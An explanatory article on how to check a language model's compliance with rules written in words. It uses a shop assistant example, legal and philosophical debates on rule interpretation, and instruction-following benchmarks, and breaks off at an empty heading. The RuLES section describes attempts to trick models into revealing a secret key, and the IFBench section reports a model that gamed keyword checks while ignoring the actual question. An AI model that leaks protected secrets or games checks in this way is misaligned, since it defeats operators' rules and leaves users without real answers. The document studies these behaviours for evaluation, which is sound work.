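# Checking whether a language model followed a rule written in words

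## What it means to check a rule

A language model is a computer program, trained on a very large body of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks by producing text. Companies that build products on these models steer them largely with rules in ordinary language, such as "keep replies short", "give no legal advice" or "run the tests before saving a change". A rule here is one instruction in words that somebody expects the model to obey. The model complies with a rule when its behaviour meets what the rule requires in the case at hand.

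Some rules can be checked by counting words. Others require records that never appear in the reply, or a judgement on which careful readers differ. Usually nothing signals that a rule was broken, because models don't produce explicit error messages as ordinary software does when it fails. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out this difference.

### How rules reach a model

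A model receives a conversation as a list of messages, each labeled with its source. In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), system messages come from OpenAI, developer messages from the company that builds an application on the model, user messages from the person typing, and tool messages from programs that the model calls, such as an order database. The standing instructions that a developer places before a conversation are usually called the system prompt, although in OpenAI's format they are developer messages. OpenAI ranks these sources. A developer's instruction outranks a user's, and text from a tool has no authority unless a higher-ranked instruction grants it some. For example, if a shop's developer message sets a refund limit, the limit still applies when a customer types that it doesn't.

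The *Model Spec* is a rulebook that OpenAI trains its models to follow. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the document as partly a target, which the company's released models do not yet fully meet.

Coding agents, which are models that work through programming tasks by running commands and editing files, take many of their rules from instruction files, which contain standing instructions that the agent reads before or during work. More than 60,000 open-source projects use the open format AGENTS.md, whose sample files contain rules such as "Single quotes, no semicolons" and an instruction to run the tests before committing a change. Claude Code, the AI company Anthropic's coding agent, reads a similar file called CLAUDE.md. The program passes the file's text to the model as a user message after the system prompt, and Anthropic warns in its documentation that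 there is "no guarantee of strict compliance".

Some of these rules reach the model late or not at all. A skill file holds instructions for one kind of task. According to Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills*, the agent starts with only each skill's name and description, and reads the rest if it judges the skill relevant. According to Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code*, a CLAUDE.md file in a subfolder enters the conversation only when the agent reads a file in that folder. It drops out when the program condenses a long session to save space, and returns when the agent next reads a file there. Before calling a rule broken, a checker needs to know that the model had it, because a model that never received a rule may produce the same output as one that ignored it. Claude Code can log which instruction files it loaded, when and why, which helps distinguish the two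 cases.

### What a checker can see

A checker has at least the model's output. Many deployments also keep an action log, which records what an agent did, including its tool calls and their order. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is a third kind of evidence, though OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of it.

When researchers can read a model's reasoning, they find things that the answer leaves out. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes an experiment in which reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download answered questions containing misleading hints. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The reasoning is therefore worth reading, but a keyword match proves only that the model mentioned the hint. Earlier studies also found that written reasoning does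 not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so reasoning that mentions a rule can suggest whether the model followed it but doesn't prove it.

Checkers also differ in what they know. A shop's customer sees the reply but usually not the system prompt, so the customer may not know which rules exist. The shop has both the prompt and the log. An outside assessor can know more than the agent did. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) checks twenty rules against the logs of a telecom support agent, and its tests for four of them use information about the customer's technical problem that the agent never had. A verdict that the agent broke one of those four rules may be correct and still be a poor reason to blame the agent.

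### Six rules and one reply

Take a shop whose support assistant works under six rules:

1. Reply in at most 80 words.
2. Open with a greeting.
3. If the customer is angry, open with an apology.
4. If the customer requests a refund, state the 30-day limit.
5. Look up the order before promising a refund.
6. Be warm without being effusive.

An angry customer asks for a refund. The assistant's reply has 92 words, opens with a greeting, states the 30-day limit and promises a refund. According to the action log, the assistant looked up the order after promising the refund.

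Checking the length limit (rule 1) requires counting words. The reply has 92, twelve over the limit, so the assistant broke the rule. A code check, a program that decides compliance without human or model judgement, can settle this. Someone still has to decide whether "30-day" counts as one word or two, but the reply is too long under any sensible convention. Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) call such requirements logic constraints in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs*, and distinguish them from semantic constraints, such as a positive tone, which require interpreting the text.

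Checking the greeting and the refund limit (rules 2 and 4) requires reading the reply. The reply has both, so the assistant followed both rules. Searching for "30" with a program would almost be enough to check the limit, but it would give the wrong result if a reply said "a month" or mentioned the limit only to waive it. Rule 4 also has an applicability condition, the part of a rule that says when it applies. The condition clearly holds here because the customer explicitly asked for a refund.

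The condition in rule 3 (the apology) is harder to check. The example states that the customer is angry, but in a real transcript someone has to infer this from a curt sentence or two. Once we know the rule applies, the rest is easy. The reply opens with a greeting instead of an apology, so the assistant broke rule 3, though it could hardly have followed that rule while obeying rule 2 to the letter.

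A rule's conditions also affect which runs a checker should count. The telecom logs in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* cover 456 runs of a model from February 2025. One rule required the agent to identify the customer before changing an account. It applied in 302 of the runs, and the agent never broke it. The other 154 runs give no evidence about whether the agent obeys the rule, so scoring them as successes would overstate the evidence that it does.

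Checking rule 5, the order lookup, requires the log, because the reply would read the same if the assistant had looked up the order first. The log does contain a lookup, but it came after the promise, so the assistant broke the rule. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a checker for customer-service agents that would come close to catching this. It runs when the agent is about to call a tool and goes through every requirement in turn. It relies only on values that tool results confirm, not on the customer's claims, and treats a required step that the agent has not performed as not met. The lookup was such a step when the assistant made the promise. But the assistant made the promise in a message, without calling a tool, so the shop would have to run the check on outgoing messages too, or compare times afterwards.

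Even if the order turns out to qualify for a refund, which would make the promise sound, the assistant still broke rule 5. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), a paper on training support agents, gives another example of a true statement that breaks a rule. An agent looks up a referral bonus and tells a customer the amount. The figure is correct, but it is the bonus for the person who sent the invitation, and the disclosure rules forbid repeating it to the customer, who is the friend who received the invitation. The paper therefore scores compliance separately from factual support. The model that judges compliance receives the rulebook, the dialogue, the case records and any material the agent retrieved.

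Deciding whether a reply is warm without being effusive (rule 6) takes judgement. The facts of the example do not settle it, and the full text of the reply might not either. Nepal, Soh and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked*, audited a career-advice chatbot against its own system prompt. The prompt limited replies to two sentences, and 72% of replies met the limit. It also instructed the chatbot not to "be overly agreeable or automatically validate everything the user says", but the chatbot praised, approved or reassured in 51.7% of its turns. Nepal and colleagues count that as a failure. A lenient reader could object that half is not everything, and that about 40% of the praise in a hand-checked sample was brief openers such as "Great". They answer that substantive praise alone still appears in roughly a third of turns. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so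 the percentages are out of date, but it is still hard to say how much praise is too much when checking newer models.

Anthropic advises users of Claude Code to write instructions "concrete enough to verify", such as "Use 2-space indentation" instead of "Format code properly". The shop could similarly replace rule 6 with a ban on exclamation marks. A program could check that ban, but the shop would no longer be checking warmth.

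### Three questions about one failure

The word count alone shows that the assistant broke a rule. A reply complies with the whole set only if it meets every rule in force, so one failure means it does not comply. Knowing whether any rule was broken may be enough for a shop that wants to hold back bad replies and generate new ones.

The assistant broke rules 1, 3 and 5, and it is unclear whether it broke rule 6. Naming the specific rules broken is called localisation. It is harder than detecting that some rule was broken, because a checker can be right that something is wrong but name the wrong rule. Su and colleagues built a system that does both. It splits an instruction into separate constraints, checks each one, combines the results into a single yes or no, and reports which constraint failed.

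*CompliBench* (Yang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tests how well language models judge contact-centre dialogues, and it distinguishes detecting a violation from identifying the rule that applies. One measure credits the judge for flagging a bad turn even if it names the wrong rule. A stricter measure requires the right rule and the right verdict at every turn of the conversation. In one insurance dialogue, an agent transfers a caller to a human and then says a polite goodbye. The judge correctly found no violation in the goodbye, but matched it to the rule about transfer requests instead of the rule about ending calls politely.

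The instruction that caused a behaviour may not be the rule the assistant broke. The assistant broke the apology rule, most likely because the greeting rule determined the opening words. It broke the length limit, perhaps because stating the refund limit and sounding warm used up the space. The premature promise may have come from a habit of agreeing to requests, learned in training, rather than from any instruction. These are all guesses that nothing in the reply or the log can confirm. The direct test is rule ablation, which means removing a rule, running the model again and comparing the replies.

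Running a model once with a rule and once without can mislead, because its behaviour varies between runs. Griffiths (2026), in *Measuring AGENTS.md*, gave a coding agent the same tasks in two copies of a project, one with a twelve-line instruction file and one without. On the harder task, the agent was 44% slower with the file in a single run per copy, but over five runs per copy, the median run was about a tenth better with it. Five runs on one project is still weak evidence. Griffiths also attributes the agent's shorter edits on the easier task to one line of the file, about keeping changes small. That line may well be the cause, but the experiment added or removed the whole file, so it cannot separate the line's effect from that of the other eleven.

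In the same experiment, the agent left the project's protected files alone in every run, including the runs without the instruction file. Anyone who checked only whether the agent obeyed would have found perfect compliance but no evidence that the instruction caused it.

### Measures of accuracy and agreement

Checkers make mistakes, whether they are people, programs or graders, which are language models asked to decide whether another model's behaviour complied with a rule. A checker can report a violation where the model complied (a false alarm) or pass a breach as compliant (a missed violation). Yang and colleagues found both. In one dialogue, the grader objected when an agent offered to send a link to "this call channel" instead of the customer's selected channel, although an earlier step had made the call the only channel. In others, it accepted an agent that kept talking when the rule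 required a transfer to a human.

Precision is the share of reported violations that are real. Recall is the share of real violations that the checker reports. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is low if either is low.

Suppose a grader reports that the assistant broke rules 1 and 2 in the shop's reply. If we leave out rule 6, the correct list is 1, 3 and 5. The grader therefore raised a false alarm about the greeting (rule 2) and missed the violations involving the apology and the lookup (rules 3 and 5). Its precision is one half, its recall is one third and its F1 is 0.4. It is still right that the assistant broke at least one rule.

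These measures require a correct answer to compare with. Software testers use the word oracle for whatever decides whether a result is correct, and the only oracle available for rule 6 is the opinion of readers. We therefore need to know how often readers agree. Kappa measures how far their agreement exceeds chance, as a fraction of the maximum possible excess: (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement). It is 1 when readers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance.

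The correction for chance matters most when violations are rare. Two readers who each mark five replies in a hundred at random will agree on about ninety, nearly all of them replies that neither marked. Nepal and colleagues had two people code 100 of the chatbot's turns for whether it had challenged the user, which it almost never did. Kappa was only 0.34. A version of kappa that adjusts for rarity gave 0.86, which corresponds to agreement on 93 of the 100 turns. Both figures are correct, but the lower one is a better indication that the coding may be unreliable on the few turns where a challenge might have occurred.

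For the telecom logs, a second program, written separately from the same rule texts, gave the same result as the first for all twenty rules in all 456 runs. This perfect agreement is good evidence that the code has no errors, but it is not evidence that the rules were interpreted correctly, because both programs used the same interpretation.

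## How a rule written in words differs from a program

Chen and colleagues treat a prompt as software written in ordinary language, with the model as the machine that runs it. The comparison is useful, but programs are also hard to check, for reasons that computer scientists worked out long before language models existed.

### Why programs are hard to check

Running a program on an input shows what it does with that input. A specification, the description of what the program should do, usually covers more inputs than anyone can try, so running the program usually can't confirm that it meets the specification. A proof could cover every input, but no general method can tell whether such a proof exists. Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs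 have the property or none do.

No algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it ever prints more than 80 words. If one could, it could also tell whether any program P finishes. We could write a new program that runs P with its output hidden and then prints 100 words, so that it exceeds 80 words only if P finishes. Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no algorithm can tell whether every program finishes.

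The theorem concerns all programs at once, so programmers can still prove that particular programs meet particular specifications. They can also test any program on chosen inputs, but a test needs an oracle to judge the result. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a function that takes a record of inputs and observed responses and returns true, false or, for some records, nothing. The paper compares it with an imaginary "ground truth" that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so an unsound oracle misses violations. It is complete if it accepts everything that is correct, so an incomplete oracle raises false alarms. Oracles cannot in general be both sound and complete, though a word counter comes very close for a length limit.

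Testers can use partial oracles, which detect some faults even when the right answer is unknown. A crash is a fault in almost any program. Testers may also know how two answers should relate. For example, changing a customer's name should not change the refund limit in a shop's reply. When these methods are not enough, a person has to judge the output. Barr and colleagues described this as the usual situation in industry at the time.

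Prompts and programs differ in what the written text does, not in whether they need judgement. If a shop writes its refund procedure as code, the text determines what happens, because the computer executes it exactly as written, even if it promises refunds too early. If the shop instead writes the procedure as a rule for a language model, the text only influences what happens, and someone then uses the same text as the standard for judging the result. A model that promises a refund too early has departed from its instructions, and nothing in the way it works prevents that.

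### Fixed meanings, repeatable runs and traces

The shop's assistant had six rules: use at most 80 words, greet the customer, apologize to angry customers, state the 30-day refund limit, look up the order before promising anything, and be warm without being effusive. Chen and colleagues list ten differences between prompts and conventional software, several of which affect how the shop can check these rules.

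One difference is that a program is written in a formal language. The language's definition fixes what each statement does, but no such definition exists for what counts as opening with a greeting. "Hello" counts, "Thank you for your message" may, and "Good news about your order!" probably doesn't. The shop could write a program that accepts a reply only if its first word is on a list. That program would return a definite verdict on all three, but the shop might still think some of the verdicts were wrong.

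Mistakes in the text also have different effects. A misplaced bracket can stop a program from running. If the shop types "at least 80 words" instead of "at most", the model will write fluent, longer replies, and nobody will see an error message. Some mistakes in a program also produce no error message, such as typing 800 in place of 80.

Programs are also usually deterministic, meaning that the same input gives the same output. Chen and colleagues note that a language model can give different outputs for the same prompt, but they don't measure how much the outputs vary. Some conventional programs vary too, for example because they use random numbers, but a programmer can usually reproduce a run by using the same random numbers again.

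Because of this variation, checking one reply shows only whether that reply followed the rule. Judging whether the assistant obeys the greeting rule in general requires estimating how often it does so. Suppose it omits the greeting in one reply out of twenty, independently each time. The chance that ten replies in a row all contain a greeting is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%, so a test that short would probably find no omissions. The shop would need to check 59 replies for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It would also have to repeat the test after switching to a new model, because a different model would be interpreting the same prompt.

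If the checker is a grader, its verdicts may vary too. Barr and colleagues allow for oracles that are right only with some probability, and point out that repeated sampling can give any desired level of confidence if the oracle does clearly better than a coin toss. Repeated sampling helps when a grader's errors on a reply are random, but a grader that misreads the rule the same way every time will repeat its wrong verdict.

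When an ordinary program fails, the programmer often gets a stack trace, a list of the functions that were running at that moment. The trace shows where the program failed, which gives the programmer somewhere to start even if the mistake is elsewhere. The programmer can also run the code line by line and inspect its values. With a model, according to Chen and colleagues, developers can only adjust the prompt and see what changes. The shop's assistant receives all six rules together with the customer's message, and any word of the reply may depend on any part of that text. The action log does not record which instruction, if any, led to the early promise. Some debugging methods try to make up for this by recovering a program-like structure from the instructions.

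### Rules about the order of events

The shop could enforce the lookup rule in code by making the function that promises a refund require the lookup result as an input. No promise could then go out without a lookup. A sentence in a prompt doesn't block the promise, and a violation shows only in the log.

Testers of ordinary software also look beyond a program's output. Barr and colleagues count running time, database contents and power consumption as observations, and their oracles evaluate whole sequences of events. An oracle for the lookup rule is easy to define. It accepts a log only if every promise of a refund comes after a lookup of the same order. Applying it is harder, because "You'll have your money back by Friday" promises a refund without using the word "promise" or "refund". And following some rules about process leaves nothing to observe. If the shop told its assistant to consider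 the customer's point of view before answering, no tool call would show when it did so.

### Cases that the author did not foresee

A program does something in every case, including those its author never considered. With a rule in words, it may be unclear whether the rule applies. Legal philosophers have argued about this problem for decades, often using the example of whether a ban on vehicles in a park covers bicycles.

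Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, considered a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids cars, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of settled cases, or people could not communicate, and that around the core lies a "penumbra" of debatable ones. Someone has to decide these cases. Deduction can show that the rule forbids toy cars if they are vehicles, but it cannot settle whether they are.

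The shop's refund rule also has a core and a penumbra. "I want a refund" is in the core. A customer who asks whether the shop can "do something about" a broken kettle is in the penumbra, and a checker who marks the refund limit as missing from the reply has decided that this question counts as a refund request.

Lon Fuller, a law professor at Harvard, objected in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) that even the clear cases depend on what the rule is for. He imagined local patriots who want to put a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. He also imagined a law against sleeping in railway stations. A passenger waiting for a delayed train at three in the morning dozes off sitting upright, while another man settles down with a blanket and pillow but is still awake when the police arrive. Fuller suggested that a judge could release the passenger and fine the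 other man and still be faithful to the law.

Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, replies that the truck is a troubling example only because a truck is a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the rule. Words carry meaning from one situation to another by convention; otherwise people could not understand sentences they had never heard before. On this view, Fuller's examples show that clear language sometimes gives a bad result, not that language is unclear until we know its purpose. Tamanaha (2008), in *Revisiting Hart v. Fuller*, saw what looked like a strong consensus on Hart's side.

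The shop's simplest rule, the 80-word limit, could produce a case like Fuller's. A customer writes that a heater is smoking, and the assistant replies with 110 words of safety instructions. The reply breaks the rule, and most people would be glad that it did. Hart later suggested, in *The Concept of Law*, that rules are always open to exceptions that nobody can list in advance. Schauer thinks Hart is wrong about rules in general. A legal system may accept some bad results to keep judges or police officers from rewriting rules whenever they think they know better.

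The shop has to make the same choice. It can tell its checker to report every reply over 80 words and leave exceptions to a manager, or it can let the checker grant them. If it doesn't say which, two careful readers may agree on what the rule means but reach opposite verdicts on the heater reply. The pace of work could also matter. Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida (2020), in *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, found that moral purposes affected how people interpreted rules when conditions favoured spontaneous judgement, while analytic conditions led them to keep closer to the text. So the disagreement among readers that researchers have measured for several kinds of rule is not always a sign of unclear wording.

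### Open texture and vagueness

Hart drew on an idea of the philosopher Friedrich Waismann, who argued in 1945 that there can be cases that even precise words do not settle. Waismann imagined checking that there is a cat next door, then seeing the creature grow to a gigantic size or come back to life after dying. It would be unclear whether it was still a cat. In *Open Texture and Analyticity*, Shapiro and Roberts (2019) say a word has open texture if there could be something for which neither the word's established use nor the facts determine whether it applies. They take a more realistic example, "mother", from Simon Blackburn. People rarely had trouble applying the word until technology allowed one woman to produce the egg, another to carry the child and a third to raise it.

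The shop's apology rule has a similar gap. Its author assumed that customers write their own messages. If a customer's software agent sends a curt complaint, it is unclear whether the customer is angry. The shop can amend the rule to cover agents, but another unforeseen case may come up later. Waismann held that more accurate rules can fix vagueness but not open texture. Shapiro and Roberts explain that this is because nobody knows beforehand where the doubt will arise.

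Critics have questioned how widely the idea applies. Many philosophers hold that words such as "gold" refer to whatever kind of thing science discovers gold to be, so classifying a strange new sample would require more chemistry, not a decision about language. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that people classify things for many purposes besides science. "Greeting" and "customer" do not name scientific kinds, so this objection does little to help the shop. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* instead criticizes Waismann for not properly separating what words mean from what people can know.

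If Waismann is right, no wording can rule out every future doubt, but such doubts may still be rare. The shop might answer customers for years without meeting a case that its refund rule leaves open. Doubt can also arise with code. A program with a field for "angry" will always take one branch or the other, but someone has to decide how to fill in the field, and that decision can be as doubtful as a reader's decision about whether the word applies.

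Vagueness is a separate problem because a rule's author can foresee it. In Schauer's example, a rule that drivers must use their lights after dark is clear at noon and midnight but will obviously cause arguments at dusk. Other rules are vague in nearly every case. Montana once had a law that required only "reasonable" and "prudent" driving, with no numerical speed limit, and a court struck it down in 1998.

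The tone rule falls somewhere between these two. An insult is clearly not warm, and three paragraphs of compliments are clearly effusive, but most replies a shop would send are in between. Shapiro and Roberts mention the usual fix, which is to pick a number, such as calling a man tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. That works because tallness is already about height, and only the cut-off was missing. Warmth has no agreed unit, so the shop would first have to choose something else to count.

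### What past behaviour can prove

So far the rule has been known, but what it requires has been in doubt. A well-known puzzle concerns the reverse problem of working out the rule from behaviour. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised it in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), and Saul Kripke gave the most discussed version in a 1982 book. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke’s Wittgenstein* sets out the steps.

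Suppose a student has only ever added numbers below 57. Define a function called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if x and y are both less than 57, and 5 otherwise.

A student asked for 68 + 57 answers 125. A sceptic replies that the correct answer is 5, because by "plus" the student has always meant quus, a function that matches addition on every sum the student has ever done but gives 5 for this one. The student could appeal to a more basic rule, such as counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting them together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "count" in the same way, along with any further rule the student offers.

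Saying that the student is disposed to give the sum does not help either. People's dispositions are finite, since some numbers are too large for anyone to add in a lifetime, and they include dispositions to make mistakes. A disposition also concerns what the student will answer, but the question was what the student *should* answer. The sceptic concludes that no fact makes it true that the student meant plus. More evidence would not help, because the sceptic already allows us to know everything about the student's mind and past behaviour.

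Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts that there is no such fact and explains the practice without it. On his account, people say that someone means addition when that person's answers agree with theirs in enough cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) reviews the main alternatives. David Lewis argued that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus, whose definition contains an extra "otherwise", but Paul Boghossian doubts that this notion of naturalness extends to mathematical functions. Others identify meaning with a person's stable dispositions in normal conditions. Critics object that this view cannot define "normal" in a way that excludes quus without already assuming what the person means. John McDowell rejects the assumption that starts the regress, that understanding a rule always means interpreting it. According to the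 encyclopedia article *Rule Following*, some Wittgenstein scholars deny that he intended a paradox.

Kripke's sceptical argument applies to programs as well as to prompts. It is about addition, and Kripke extends it to calculators. If it succeeds, it undermines the phrase "at most 80 words" and the code that counts the words equally. A checker can leave that question to philosophers and still learn from a premise that replies to the argument mostly accept, that a finite record of behaviour fits many different rules.

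Suppose the shop's logs contain 200 refund requests, and the assistant stated the 30-day limit every time. If all 200 customers wrote in English, the record fits both the shop's rule and a rule to state the limit only to customers who write in English. A few tests in Spanish would distinguish these two, but they would not rule out a rule that changes for orders larger than any in the logs. This ambiguity matters when someone uses past compliance to predict future compliance, or tries to work out from a model's behaviour which rule it has learned. Someone judging a single reply can still check it against the shop's written rule.

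### Acting in accord with a rule and following it

If someone writes 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 and continues with 12, 14, 16, the continuation accords with the rule "add 2", in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's terms, because it is what the rule requires. This would be true even if the writer had copied the numbers from a list without noticing the pattern. Following a rule requires more than acting in accord with it. Reiland's *Rule-Following II* describes it as being both guided and constrained by something general. On Boghossian's account, a person follows a rule when accepting it causes, in the right way, behaviour that the rule explains and makes reasonable.

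A reply complies with a rule if it does what the rule requires, whatever the assistant's reason. The shop's assistant may greet customers because its training made greetings habitual, in which case its reply complies with the greeting rule without following it. A rule can also affect a reply that breaks it. For example, the assistant might write 92 words under an 80-word limit when it would have written 150 without the limit.

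A programmer can often find out directly whether an instruction in code produced a result. An already sorted list looks the same whether or not the sorting function ran, but a trace shows whether it ran. The nearest equivalent for a model is rule ablation, which can show that the model complies just as often without the rule.

Philosophers disagree about whether guidance by a rule can be explained any further. Boghossian sees a regress: to apply a rule, a person must infer what it requires in the present case, but inference is itself a way of following rules. Crispin Wright concludes that in the most basic cases nothing really guides us. Alexander Miller answers that someone trained in a practice can apply a rule directly, without inference. It is unclear which of these descriptions, if any, fits a language model. The shop can still test whether the greeting rule affects replies by deleting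 it and seeing whether they change. The cause doesn't matter to a customer who only wants a polite and accurate reply, but it matters to the shop if it wants to know which sentence of its prompt to rewrite, or whether the greetings will continue after a change of model.

### Why some rules are easy to check

Many rules written in words are still trivial to check. Nobody needs a theory of meaning to see that 92 is more than 80, or that a file uses two spaces of indentation. With such a rule, it is clear how the words apply in the cases that actually come up. The rule is always in force, or its condition is as easy to check as its requirement. The checker has a record that contains the evidence, and there is a definite boundary between compliance and violation. The rule's author has also either listed the exceptions or decided that there are none.

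The shop's rules meet these conditions to different degrees, and the shop could bring most of them closer:

| Rule | Obstacle to a code check | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| At most 80 words | Hyphenated words; unlisted exceptions | A counting convention and a decision on exceptions |
| Open with a greeting | Doubtful greetings | A list of accepted openings |
| Apologise if the customer is angry | Someone has to infer the anger | A fixed trigger, such as a complaint form |
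| State the refund limit on request | Indirect requests; many possible wordings | A refund form and a standard sentence |
| Look up the order before promising a refund | No evidence in the reply; promises take many forms | A log with times, and a tool that issues every promise |
| Be warm without being effusive | No unit and no boundary | Nothing that keeps the rule's meaning |

Most of these changes make the check wrong in some cases. If the rule relies on a list of accepted openings, "Lovely to hear from you" counts as a violation unless somebody included it. If the trigger is a complaint form, a furious customer who uses the ordinary chat window gets no apology, and the code check still reports full compliance.

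## Tests with rules that code can check

A researcher measuring how often models obey rules can avoid many of these difficulties by using only rules that a short program can check. Then nobody has to judge the replies, and anyone who repeats the scoring gets the same verdicts. Such a test could include the shop's 80-word limit unchanged, but not its rule about warmth.

### IFEval and RuLES

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced IFEval, the most popular test of this kind. Its roughly 500 prompts contain 25 types of instructions, such as "write in more than 400 words". A short Python function checks each type.

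IFEval reports four scores, combining two ways of counting successes with two ways of checking replies. The instruction-level score is the share of all instructions the model followed. The prompt-level score is the share of prompts in which the model followed every instruction, so a reply that follows two of three instructions counts as a failure.

Strict scoring checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Loose scoring also accepts a reply that passes after some cleaning, such as removing the first or last line or the marks for bold and italics. *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025) gives the example of a model writing "Sure, here is the answer:" before correct JSON, a data format that programs read. The reply fails the strict check but passes the loose one. A person would hardly notice the extra line, but a program that expects JSON might stop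 with an error, so the choice of score depends on whether a person or a program will use the reply.

The choice between strict and loose scoring can change a score by several points. In the *Sabiá-3 Technical Report* (2024), OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 83.7 under strict scoring and 88.4 under loose scoring. Loose scoring can also pass replies that break the rule. If the shop's 92-word reply began with a 15-word greeting line, removing that line would leave 77 words, which meets the 80-word limit.

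*Can LLMs Follow Simple Rules?* (Mu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model follows rules when the user tries to make it break them, unlike IFEval, where the user wants the instructions followed. The test, called RuLES, has 15 scenarios. In one, the model is given a key that it must not reveal. The user may ask for the key, announce that the rules have changed, or start a story in which a character finds the key in an old book. A program a few lines long then searches the reply for forbidden or required text. GPT-4, the best model at the time, failed 255 of 870 handwritten cases. By 2024, a newer version of GPT-4 scored 9.5 out of 10 on a revised set of cases.

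Searching for text finds some violations that a hurried reader might miss. Several models refused to reveal the key but quoted it in the refusal, as in "I'm sorry, I cannot repeat the secret key 'opensesame'." The search also misses some violations. In the revised RuLES, Mu and colleagues look for an exact match when a rule forbids something, so if the password is "Open Sesame", a reply containing "open sesame" passes. One of the test messages asks for a poem whose lines begin with the letters of the secret. Such a poem would also pass, even though it reveals the key.

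In 2023, Mu and colleagues also tested whether models could recognise violations that a few lines of code can find. They gave models 1,098 pairs of user messages and replies, already scored by the programs, and had them decide whether each reply broke a rule. Most models had trouble with this. GPT-4 was right 82.1% of the time. It found 94% of the violations, but about a quarter of the violations it reported were false alarms. The next best model, Claude 2, was right 71.9% of the time, and several others did little better than chance.

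A reliable checker can also help produce better replies. Mu and colleagues had a small model, Llama-2 7B, write 32 replies to each message and kept one that passed the check, if any did. This raised the model's score by about 3.3 points out of 10. The shop could do this for its length limit, but it has no program that can check most of its other rules.

### Learning the test instead of the skill

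By 2025, IFEval had become so easy that some models with only two billion parameters scored above 80%. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that developers had trained models on IFEval's 25 types of instruction without teaching them to follow precise instructions in general. They built IFBench, which has 300 prompts and 58 new types of instruction, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. People checked that the task and the added requirement were compatible in every prompt. Leading models of the time, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored below 50%.

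That drop is weaker evidence of overfitting than it looks, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult requirements, and even a model with a fully general skill might do worse on them. One of their training experiments is more convincing because it kept the types of instruction the same and changed only the numbers. For example, they trained a model on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested it on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the same range as the test, so part of what it learned was tied to particular numbers.

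The IFBench scores are for models from the first half of 2025, and developers have released much stronger ones since. Researchers still use both tests. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (August 2026) reports strict scores on each.

Because a program can score any number of replies with very little computation, developers can also use these checks for training. Pyatkin and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many replies and training makes replies like the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded replies that passed the checks. A model with eight billion parameters improved from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general answer quality, fell from 33.5 to 21.3.

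In one example from such training, the prompt contained a maths problem about how far a flower shop should cut its prices. It also required at least 972 words, four keywords, five uses of the word "interview" and six highlighted sections. The model wrote the keywords in bold over and over and never mentioned flowers or prices. A reply like this can pass every check because none of them tests whether the model answered the question.

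Pyatkin and colleagues added a second reward from a model that predicts which replies people prefer. A reply that passed the checks earned an extra point if its predicted quality was above a threshold and lost half a point otherwise. The AlpacaEval 2 score recovered to 31.6, but the IFBench score fell back to 30. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, instead addresses the problem in the scoring, giving zero to any reply that is in the wrong language, incoherent or very repetitive, however many explicit instructions it follows. Both methods bring back some of the judgement that code checks were meant to avoid, because someone or something has to decide which replies are good or coherent.

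### Instructions written from code

Checking a word limit or a required keyword reveals little about the steps that led to a reply. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Complex Logical Instruction Generation*, test long procedures with instructions generated from programs. Their system, LogicIFGen, takes a function that solves a programming-contest problem and replaces its names with meaningless letters. A language model then describes the function in words, one step at a time. The model under test receives the description and some input data, and has to work through the steps in text without writing code. Running the original function on the same data gives the correct answer.

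Here the program was written before the description, so the program determines what the description was supposed to mean, whereas someone has to work out what the shop's rules require. Five of the paper's co-authors compared descriptions with code and judged 97% of the descriptions complete and correct. A few failures may therefore be due to errors or gaps in the description.

LogicIFGen also checks intermediate steps. The function keeps counts, such as how many times a loop ran, and the tested model has to report them. The model passes an instruction only if its final answers and its counts are right. In August 2025, the best model, GPT-5, passed 85% of 426 instructions, and GPT-4o passed 21%. On the hardest third, Claude Sonnet 4 gave correct final answers for 73% of the instructions but correct answers and counts for 51%.

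In one of the failures, the model had to sort items into groups and report how many statements about them were invalid or contradictory. It correctly reported one such statement, but it counted 12 uses of a helper procedure instead of 13 because it skipped a point where the procedure should have called itself. Zhang and colleagues take such cases as a sign that models can reach correct answers without strictly following the steps. That happened here, but a wrong count alone doesn't prove that a model skipped a step, since it could perform every step and lose count.

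### Rules as finite automata

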